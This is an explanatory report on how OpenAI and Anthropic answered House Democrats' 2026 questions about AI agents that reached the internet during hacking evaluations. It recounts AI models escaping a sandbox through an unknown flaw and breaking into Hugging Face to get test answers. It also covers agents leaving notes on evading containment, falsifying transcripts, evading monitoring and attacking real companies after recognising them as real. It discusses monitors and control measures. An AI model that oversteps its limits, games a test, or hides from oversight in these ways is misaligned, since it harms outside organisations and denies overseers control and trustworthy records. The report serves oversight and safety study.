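# How OpenAI and Anthropic answered House Democrats' 2026 questions about escaped AI agents

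## What the companies had disclosed, and what members of Congress can demand

In July 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), disclosed that their AI models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in those tests. On August 10 a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California sent a long list of questions to each company's chief executive, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They asked for answers by August 24 and for publication of the logs (the records of what the models did), and called for hearings. Anthropic replied on the deadline and OpenAI a week later. To judge those replies, readers need to know what the companies had already made public by August 10 and what a member of the House minority can require of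 a private company.

### How companies test for hacking ability

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human supervision. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies evaluate a model's hacking ability before releasing it, to help decide what safeguards it needs. Many of these tests are "capture the flag" exercises, which human security specialists also use for training. The testers hide a piece of secret information on a simulated network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The agent works inside a test environment, or sandbox, which normally should have no route to anyone else's machines.

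For such tests, developers commonly switch off some of the safeguards on the public version of a model, particularly the classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity. With the filters on, testers would learn how well the filters work but little about the model itself. With them off, safety depends heavily on the test environment, which was not properly contained in the July cases. Anthropic accepted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

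### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The first public disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its July 16 notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described an intrusion into part of its live systems that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish, much of it over a weekend. The agent gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement, but they did not know whose model was behind it.

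In a July 21 post titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) said that a combination of its own models was responsible for the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper introducing the collection, says that the tasks come from real software weaknesses and measure whether an agent can turn such a weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers and had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests.

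The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found and used a previously unknown flaw in software at its edge, moved through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine that was online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to get them. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Their apparent aim was to cheat, though this account of the motive rested on the two companies' own reading of the records. On July 29 OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, would make their own assessment.

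OpenAI disclosed on July 28 that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. It also said that the models had used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and had got into "a few accounts" during other evaluations. OpenAI had so far found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem at about the same time, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to tell more of its own side. The company later did so at much greater length in a technical report, OpenAI (2026).

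It was unclear how quickly OpenAI had noticed the attack. The company said its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but also that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two teams made contact. Casar and the other signatories concluded from both companies' disclosures that the intrusion began several days before OpenAI knew of it. In their letter to Altman (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they cited a Politico report that the agent had spent more than four days on the internet and targeted a second AI company.

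OpenAI also had an earlier warning. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, it said that several weeks before the Hugging Face attack it had discovered an "agent takeover" of some of its internal infrastructure, in which agents set up a message board to communicate with one another. *A secret AI framework won't work*, an issue of Transformer's weekly AI newsletter, covered the disclosure and noted that OpenAI had kept training and evaluating the models.

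### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on July 23, and its staff stopped all hacking evaluations the same day. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A run is a single test session, as Fortune (2026) explained. On July 30, the company announced that it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

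All three involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such evaluations. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But machines in the environment were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither firm noticed until the July review. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to get out, and it used basic techniques to get into its victims' systems. Anthropic had switched off its classifiers and usual monitoring, but each model kept the safety training it had received.

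Three different models were involved, and their conduct differed in ways that matter for what follows.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to have the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious damage of the three cases. In all four runs, the model identified the system as real in its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working out what to do). It continued anyway, reasoning in two of the runs that the real company must be part of the exercise.

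Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site where programmers download code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Earlier, it had tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Early in its reasoning trace, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then returned to the conclusion that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Anthropic wrote that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whether or not it believed its surroundings were real.

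The third model, an unreleased one for internal research, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw some reason for optimism because the newest of the three models had behaved best, but it warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight than the optimism because the scenarios differed as well as the models.

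On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three affected organisations, but it could reach only two of them. Neither had detected anything. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan (2026) quoted Irregular's public response that the risks would require "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, a post of August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website during a test at Irregular. As in Anthropic's case, a name used in the test happened to match a real one, and the test was mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Transformer, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had also hacked a company during testing at Irregular. All three developers had therefore relied on an outside firm's assurance that its tests were isolated, without checking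 it well enough.

### The British findings

Also on August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

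AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so there was no barrier to break, and it said this was not a sandbox escape. It also admitted that its instructions had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and that in some runs a mistake in the task made the exercise look unsolvable by legitimate means. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. The British case therefore weakens the argument that faulty isolation alone caused the July incidents.

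### Did the models "escape"?

Journalists and politicians soon used the word "escaped" for both companies' models. It describes the Hugging Face incident well enough, since OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier between them and the internet.

Whether Claude "escaped" is disputed. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reported that Claude had "escaped containment three times", which is true in the loose sense that its actions went beyond the simulation. Anthropic denies that Claude deliberately tried to escape in any of the three incidents and says that Claude reached the internet by an open path. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck drew the same distinction in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, saying that a misconfiguration had left a way out and the models used it. The House members were also careful about the distinction,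 writing to Altman about a model that "broke out" but to Amodei only about models that had gained unauthorised access.

Anthropic also said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims and conduct, although it granted that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. This claim is harder to accept. Anthropic argued that the models had received false information and acted reasonably on it. In their letter to Amodei, also published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the members objected that the evidence for what the models believed seemed to be the models' own reasoning traces, and that Anthropic's earlier research had found such traces often omit what drives a model's behaviour. Even if the traces are taken at face value, the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why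 it continued after recognising that the company was real.

There is also an objection to using "escape" for either company. The Washington Post's editorial board, in a passage quoted by Transformer, preferred "lab leak" because "escape" suggests an actor that wanted to get out, while "leak" places responsibility on the people who failed to prevent it. OpenAI's account partly supports this, because its agents were after test answers and the internet was a means of getting them. But "leak" understates what the software did, which was to find a previously unknown flaw in the system containing it.

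### What a member of the minority can demand

The August 10 letters came from individual House members rather than a committee, so the companies were not legally required to answer. According to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff, members acting on their own may seek the voluntary cooperation of officials or private persons. A company can answer such a letter in full, in part, late or not at all, and the worst it risks by not answering is bad publicity.

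A briefing is an informal meeting, usually private, where a company's staff explain a matter to members or their aides. It too requires the company's consent, and the public generally gets no transcript.

A hearing is a formal session of a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) summarizes the main House rules for hearings. The chair announces the date, place and subject, normally at least a week ahead. The public may attend unless the committee votes to close the hearing, for instance to protect national security. The chair may put witnesses under oath, and each committee member may question each witness for five minutes. Witnesses often come at the committee's invitation, which they can decline.

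A subpoena is a binding order to testify or hand over documents, so the recipient cannot lawfully ignore it. The law firm Covington's guide *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) quotes the House rule on subpoenas. Under that rule, a committee or subcommittee authorises subpoenas with a majority of its members present, but it may delegate the power to its chair. Almost all House committees have done so, though some attach conditions. If the recipient refuses to comply, the committee needs the full House's approval to seek a criminal prosecution for contempt of Congress or to go to court to enforce the subpoena.

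In 2026 Republicans held the majority in the House and so chaired its committees. A Democrat, even a committee's ranking member (its most senior Democrat), could not call an official hearing, open an official investigation or issue a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Site Visits, Information Gathering, and Oversight by Members of Congress* (2025) quotes a federal appeals court: "Election to the Congress does not give an individual subpoena power". One statute lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information that federal agencies must provide, but it does not apply to private companies.

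The minority has some procedural rights, most of which need votes from the majority party. Three members of a committee may ask its chair to call a special meeting, but if the chair does nothing, only a majority of the committee can call it. The minority may choose witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, if one is held. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) also lists the right to move that a committee subpoena a witness or documents. Such a motion succeeds only if enough members of the majority support it or stay away. In July 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee approved a Democratic motion to compel the attorney general to hand over the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a result The Hill (2025) called rare.

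According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the Speaker may, with the House's approval, appoint a special oversight committee for a matter that falls under two or more standing committees. The Speaker leads the House and comes from the majority party. The House can also set up an investigative panel by resolution, as it did in April 2020 for the coronavirus pandemic.

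Without Republican help, Casar and Matsui could still hold an unofficial hearing, publish a staff report, talk to whistleblowers or ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate. They could not force Altman or Amodei to answer questions, and neither company was legally required to meet the August 24 deadline.

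## The August 10 letters and their questions

Casar led both letters and Matsui co-led them. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, an alliance of left-leaning Democrats, and sits on the House Oversight Committee, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), a press release from his office. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to Altman and 22 signed the letter to Amodei, according to Rozen's Reuters report, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* correctly gave the total as 51 signatures, but these came from only 29 people, because everyone who signed the letter to Amodei also signed the one to Altman. Reports of "51 House Democrats" therefore count 22 people twice.

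Seven members signed only the OpenAI letter: Nanette Barragán, Angie Craig, Chris Deluzio, Val Hoyle, Suhas Subramanyam, Paul Tonko and George Whitesides. Casar's office gave no reason for the difference, either in that press release or in the companion one, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026).

The two letters share much of their text. In both, the members complained that the company had not released its logs, and they called for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards. They referred to the companies' "potential negligence" and "culpability". Casar sent a third letter the same day, asking Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings.

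Thirteen of the 17 questions to Anthropic closely match questions among the 23 to OpenAI. The shared drafting led to at least one mistake, in question 13, where the members asked Anthropic whether "this forthcoming model" would undergo new safety tests, though they had not mentioned any forthcoming model. The phrase belongs to question 20 of the OpenAI letter. The table groups the numbered questions by subject; most have several lettered parts.

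| Subject | Questions to OpenAI | Questions to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline, missed chances and earlier warnings | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Monitoring and known ability to escape | 8, 9, 10 | 8 |
| How often models had crossed their boundaries | 4, 13, 15, 17, 18 | 10, 13 |
| Which models took part, and how they were set up | 2, 3, 14 | 2, 11 |
| Classification under the Preparedness Framework | 11, 22 | none |
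| The models' aims, task prompts and scoring | 12 | 9 |
| Undisclosed software flaws | 16 | 12 |
| Reporting to authorities and others | 21 | 14 |
| Prevention, paused training and self-improving AI | 7, 19, 20 | 7 |
| The outside testing firm | none | 5, 6 |
| Attempts to obtain money | none | 15 |
| Written reasoning as evidence | none | 16 |
| What the company still did not know | 23 | 17 |

### What the members asked OpenAI

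OpenAI's July posts gave no date for any step of the attack. In question 1 of the letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar published in full, the members asked when the agent began the test, when it first tried to get past OpenAI's security, when it reached the internet and Hugging Face's internal systems, and when OpenAI stopped it. They also asked whether OpenAI had found the breach before or after Hugging Face did, which OpenAI had left unclear. In two further questions, they asked when OpenAI could have halted the agent and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident.

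On monitoring, the members asked whether OpenAI had watched the agent at all and, if so, whether as closely as in its other pre-release tests. They also asked OpenAI to confirm or deny press reports. According to one, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Reuters had also reported that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in some earlier tests. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, an online post, quotes the Reuters passage, which attributes the claim to one unnamed person and does not specify who or what disconnected the systems. An engineer who turned off a monitor would have made an ordinary, if serious, mistake, but an agent that did so would have defeated the control meant to catch it. Question 8 covered both possibilities by asking whether models had disabled or evaded monitoring and requesting a description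 of every reported case.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought this was the right focus. He told Scientific American that the incidents at the various organisations had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them.

Several questions were about frequency. In the broadest, question 13, the members asked how many times in the past year any model in use inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised boundary. Their examples included leaving a sandbox, obtaining credentials it had not been given, evading monitoring and changing its own permissions. They asked OpenAI to separate training, evaluation and everyday internal use, and to say how many of the events it had disclosed to anyone. An honest count would show whether the Hugging Face attack was an isolated event or the worst example of a common problem. But the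 members set no threshold of seriousness. A failed attempt to get past a restriction might or might not count, so a company could report a very large number or a very small one without lying. The members also asked which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of a future one.

Question 15 asked about notes that an agent had reportedly left in OpenAI's infrastructure. Three people had told Reuters that the notes, apparently meant for future versions of the agent, described how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. The members asked what each note contained, where it was and what OpenAI did about it. They also asked about the "few accounts" that OpenAI's models had entered during other evaluations. OpenAI had mentioned those accounts on July 28 without naming the services.

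### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are and what safeguards they require. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

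OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. After the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts argued that the models involved had reached Critical. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) explained that a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met the criteria on a plain reading, but conceded that the policy's reference to exploits "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether they did. In question 11, the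 members asked what level the models had been assigned, when and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began.

Question 22 returned to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had released it in February 2026 without the framework's safeguards against misalignment, which are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI defended the release by saying the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated that ability. According to the members, however, OpenAI had acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy. If so, the company had exempted the model for not demonstrating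 an ability it could not properly measure. The defence was weaker still after July, because OpenAI's agents had by then kept up an attack for days.

### Prompts, flaws, reporting and self-improvement

OpenAI had said that its models were trying to cheat on a test. In question 12, the members asked whether it had expected this, and requested the exact task prompt and scoring incentives. These details would help show whether the agents ignored a clear limit or were told to succeed by any means and scored only on success, in which case they had in part done what their developers rewarded. The members also asked for the reasoning traces or, failing that, a detailed account of whether the agents had thought about hiding their activity, avoiding shutdown or gaining more access than the task needed.

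Question 16 concerned flaws in other people's software. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores and delivers software packages, and that its models had found more flaws in it. The members asked how many previously unknown flaws the models had discovered in all, whether OpenAI had told the software's maintainers and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and whether other users were still exposed. This was perhaps the most urgent question in the letter, since attackers could use an unpatched flaw against anyone running the affected software.

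Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but OpenAI's July posts mentioned no report by OpenAI to any authority. The members asked in question 21 whether OpenAI had rules for alerting its leadership, victims, other developers and governments, and whether it had followed those rules.

The members also asked both companies to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" no repetition, and to say whether they would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself (AI that builds better AI, which does the same in turn) before those safeguards were in place. No developer could honestly give the guarantee, so a refusal would reveal little. The question about self-improvement is more probing, because OpenAI's framework already lists it as one of the three dangerous abilities the company tracks. Two related questions were easier to answer. Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI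 "paused training" after the incident, and the members asked whether this applied to all models and on what basis any training had resumed. They also asked whether the model that OpenAI was reportedly about to show the White House came from the same family as those in the attack. OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part, which does not rule out the involvement of a closely related model.

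### What was particular to Anthropic

Ten of the questions to OpenAI have no counterpart in the Anthropic letter. Four other questions went only to Anthropic, and two of these were about Irregular, the firm whose test environments had been online by mistake. The members asked whether Anthropic had verified the environment, why Irregular had failed to detect the incidents, what logging and monitoring Irregular did, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review it.

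Anthropic had already published part of the answer on July 30. It wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the evaluation logs live and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly could each have helped. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a reasonable way to handle repairs, but it left unclear how the two firms had divided the work, including whose job it had been to look for incidents. The earliest incident known at the time dated from April, so for about three months neither firm had noticed an attack on a real company.

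The members also asked for the task prompts, which Anthropic had only described. The company had said that the prompts did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information, and that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

In Question 15, the members asked how Mythos 5 had tried to get money and how close its failed attempts came to working. Anthropic had said only that it tried "several different means". The omission was substantial because that wording could describe either a harmless act, such as asking a free service for credit, or theft, such as using someone else's payment details.

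### Question 16 and the evidence of written reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task. If the models really mistook their targets for simulated systems in the exercise, they intended no harm, and the fault lay with the people who had left the connection open.

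The argument depends on what the models believed. If a model knew or strongly suspected that its targets were real and attacked them anyway, its actions would be evidence of bad aims. Properly sealing the test environment would then prevent the damage but wouldn't correct those aims.

In question 16 of the letter to Amodei, also published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the members challenged Anthropic's reliance on written reasoning. They cited the company's own paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had run any tests that did not rely on transcripts and, if not, why it considered transcripts strong enough evidence for the classification.

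Other research supports the members' premise. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning between about 40% and about 90% of the time, depending on the model. In an earlier study that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time.

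In these experiments, models left out something that had influenced them. The worry about Claude is that it invented a false belief and repeated it over many hours of work. A model can do the first without doing the second, so the research does not show that Claude's stated belief was insincere. It does show that the statement alone is not enough to establish what Claude believed. It counts in Anthropic's favour that some of the traces were unflattering. In one, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and kept attacking it.

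A model could also reason its way to a conclusion because that conclusion lets it continue, which would fall between honest error and pretence. Mythos 5 may have done this when it changed its conclusion about whether its surroundings were real. In a follow-up letter to Amodei on September 2, Casar (2026) wrote that a model reasoning "past its own correct conclusion" was exactly what question 16 had asked Anthropic to rule out.

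The members suggested four kinds of evidence that could test the belief:

- **Activation probes** are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal numerical states. A probe might detect that a model represented its target as real while writing that it was simulated. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes on two large models and could often read off the final answer well before the written reasoning revealed it, especially on easy questions.
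- **Interpretability tools** more broadly try to work out what a model's internal states mean, for instance by turning them into short descriptions in English.
- **Evaluation-awareness classifiers** estimate whether a model is treating its situation as a test.
- **Counterfactual re-runs** restart the model from some point in the original run with one thing changed. If belief in a simulation was driving the attack, then strong evidence that the internet is real should stop it. If the model attacks just as often, the belief was not doing the work that Anthropic had claimed for it.

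The re-runs are the most direct test, because they measure what a model does and not only what it writes or represents. Anthropic later did the re-runs, along with interpretability work and follow-up questions to the models, and published the results in September. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of re-runs without signs that the internet was real, and in 88% with them. It went ahead in about 45% of re-runs either way. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. In another test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 looked at the outputs from the incident one at a time and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions.

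These results are limited because edited transcripts do not exactly reproduce the original conditions, the model's answers changed with the phrasing of the questions, and Anthropic considered the interpretability findings inconclusive on their own. They still undermine the July argument about the Mythos 5 incident, where the model's stated belief had seemed to explain the most. Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on Claude's own statements. The members had therefore raised a good objection, and the tests they had named were feasible.

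Even a sincere belief would not have fully cleared the models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models can tell they are being evaluated, notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Such a model is safe only as long as it judges its surroundings correctly.

### The case for releasing the logs, and the reasons for withholding them

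The members asked both companies to publish the logs, which would include transcripts, tool calls and network traffic. When a company publishes only a summary, it chooses what readers see. On July 30, for example, Anthropic quoted a few words from the Mythos 5 run, which was almost 1,900 actions long. The full transcript would let readers see how often the model expressed doubt, what prompted it and what the model did next. Researchers with access to the model could also rerun parts of the run. Network records would let them check what the model did without relying on its own account.

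OpenAI first summarized the attack in July, writing that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a large collection of messages between agents. It concluded that hundreds of agents had worked together on the attack, and that they seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored, not in stealing answers. OpenAI's July posts mentioned neither point.

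METR's work also shows why publishing the records would not settle everything. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Both problems are reasons for more people to examine the records. In a follow-up letter to Altman on September 2, Casar (2026) argued that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. The complaint is fair as far as public checking goes, although METR took no payment for the assessment and stated that, except where its report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

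The companies had several possible reasons to hold the logs back, and they gave only some of them:

- **Victims' privacy.** Anthropic gave this reason itself. It wrote on July 30 that it could not yet release most transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations, but promised a lightly redacted transcript of the malicious-package run within a week. Eleven days later the members wrote that it had "yet to release the relevant logs".
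- **Intellectual property.** OpenAI gave this reason to METR, and limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. Competitors can learn from such text how a model works and may be able to train their own models on it.
- **Security.** The logs might contain working attacks, stolen credentials and details of flaws that nobody had yet fixed. The concern is an obvious one, but neither company gave it in July as a reason for withholding logs. OpenAI said only that it would publish a technical report after its review.
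- **Legal exposure.** Neither company cited this in its July statements, so it remains an inference. The grounds for it are strong. On August 4 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. According to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, 15 Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the incident. The law firm Steptoe warned that the agents' written notes to one another could have legal consequences. The House members' own talk of negligence would have given company lawyers a further reason for caution.

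Redaction can address much of the first and third concerns, as Anthropic's plan to publish an edited transcript implied. Waiting until developers have fixed the flaws addresses more. Neither helps with intellectual property, because the company wants to protect the reasoning itself, or with legal exposure, because the most damaging passages are also the most informative.

The members asked only for public release, though they would accept a detailed description in place of the reasoning traces. They could have asked for confidential access for congressional staff, which would have met the privacy and security objections without waiting for redaction.

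## Anthropic's answer of August 24

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. Casar's office linked to a Google Drive copy of the reply in its September 2 press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). This section reconstructs the reply from the passages Casar quoted, his description of the rest and Anthropic's own publications.

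### What the reply said

Anthropic's reply covered the three incidents it had announced on July 30. The company wrote that the earliest occurred in April 2026 and that its transcript review began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It had already given both dates in July. The July announcement gave no month for the unreleased research model's attack, but Casar's September 2 letter to Amodei, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, places it in June, so Anthropic may have told the members more about the other incidents.

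Casar wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The record supports him, since Irregular and the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, and Anthropic went looking only after another company's admission. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of August 31, Anthropic said it had watched some high-risk evaluations live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

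Anthropic repeated the July account of Mythos 5, in which the model had recognised that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The new material was a set of follow-up experiments on what the models had believed. Some were re-runs from points in the original transcripts, as the members had suggested in question 16. Anthropic described the experiments to Casar but told him little or nothing about the results.

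Anthropic also assured the lawmakers that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Anthropic later tested the claim itself and reported on September 9 that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three attacks, and that a separate filter in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two. The assurance therefore seems to hold for the hacking filters, though only on the company's own evidence. It also doesn't cover every real-world use of the models, because Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without those filters. On August 31 it was still drafting safety practices for those partners.

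### The August 31 post

A week after the reply, Anthropic published a much fuller account of what it had changed. It conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

Anthropic stopped all hacking evaluations on July 23 and had resumed them, both internally and at outside firms, by August 31. For several weeks it also suspended its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Most of this training was running again by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or install an updated filter.

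The main new safeguard was a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a second version for training, modified so that it doesn't reward models for evading it. The company also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models attack its sandboxes so that staff could fix the weaknesses the models found.

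Anthropic's September tests suggest that live blocking is the most valuable of these measures. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led them, like the model, to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to new practices. By default the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor the run live. Prompts should state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You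 do not have internet access"). A model that is told it has no access and then finds itself online has some reason to think the internet is fake, but an instruction applies whatever the model believes.

Clear limits may still lose their effect during a long run. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a point near its harmful actions and reminded it that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted far longer than three turns. A limit in the opening prompt might work better than these figures suggest, because the model would read it before committing to an attack, but relying on it would be unwise.

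In the post, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it now said they reflected both and named two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Casar cited the post in his letter but did not mention this concession, although it was more damaging to Anthropic than anything he quoted from the reply.

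Anthropic suspected that flawed training had contributed to the incidents. Some training tasks let a model earn its reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and others are impossible to solve honestly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can produce such conduct, but weak evidence about what caused the actual incidents. When Anthropic later looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single root cause.

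Anthropic also disclosed that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning. This bears on the dispute over written reasoning as evidence, because such training may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company tries to avoid it for that reason. The post does not name the models.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* made part of the response look newer than it was by reporting that Anthropic "is seconding" 150 product engineers to security. According to Anthropic, the reassignment was part of a security drive that began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer, before the company knew of the incidents.

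The post gave no date for METR's independent review. On July 30 Anthropic had said it was talking to METR about a review with access to all transcripts. A month later it was still "planning" one, while METR had already published its findings on OpenAI, as ITPro pointed out. Anthropic had restarted its hacking tests and most of the suspended training before any outside investigator had reported on what went wrong.

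### Casar's objections of September 2

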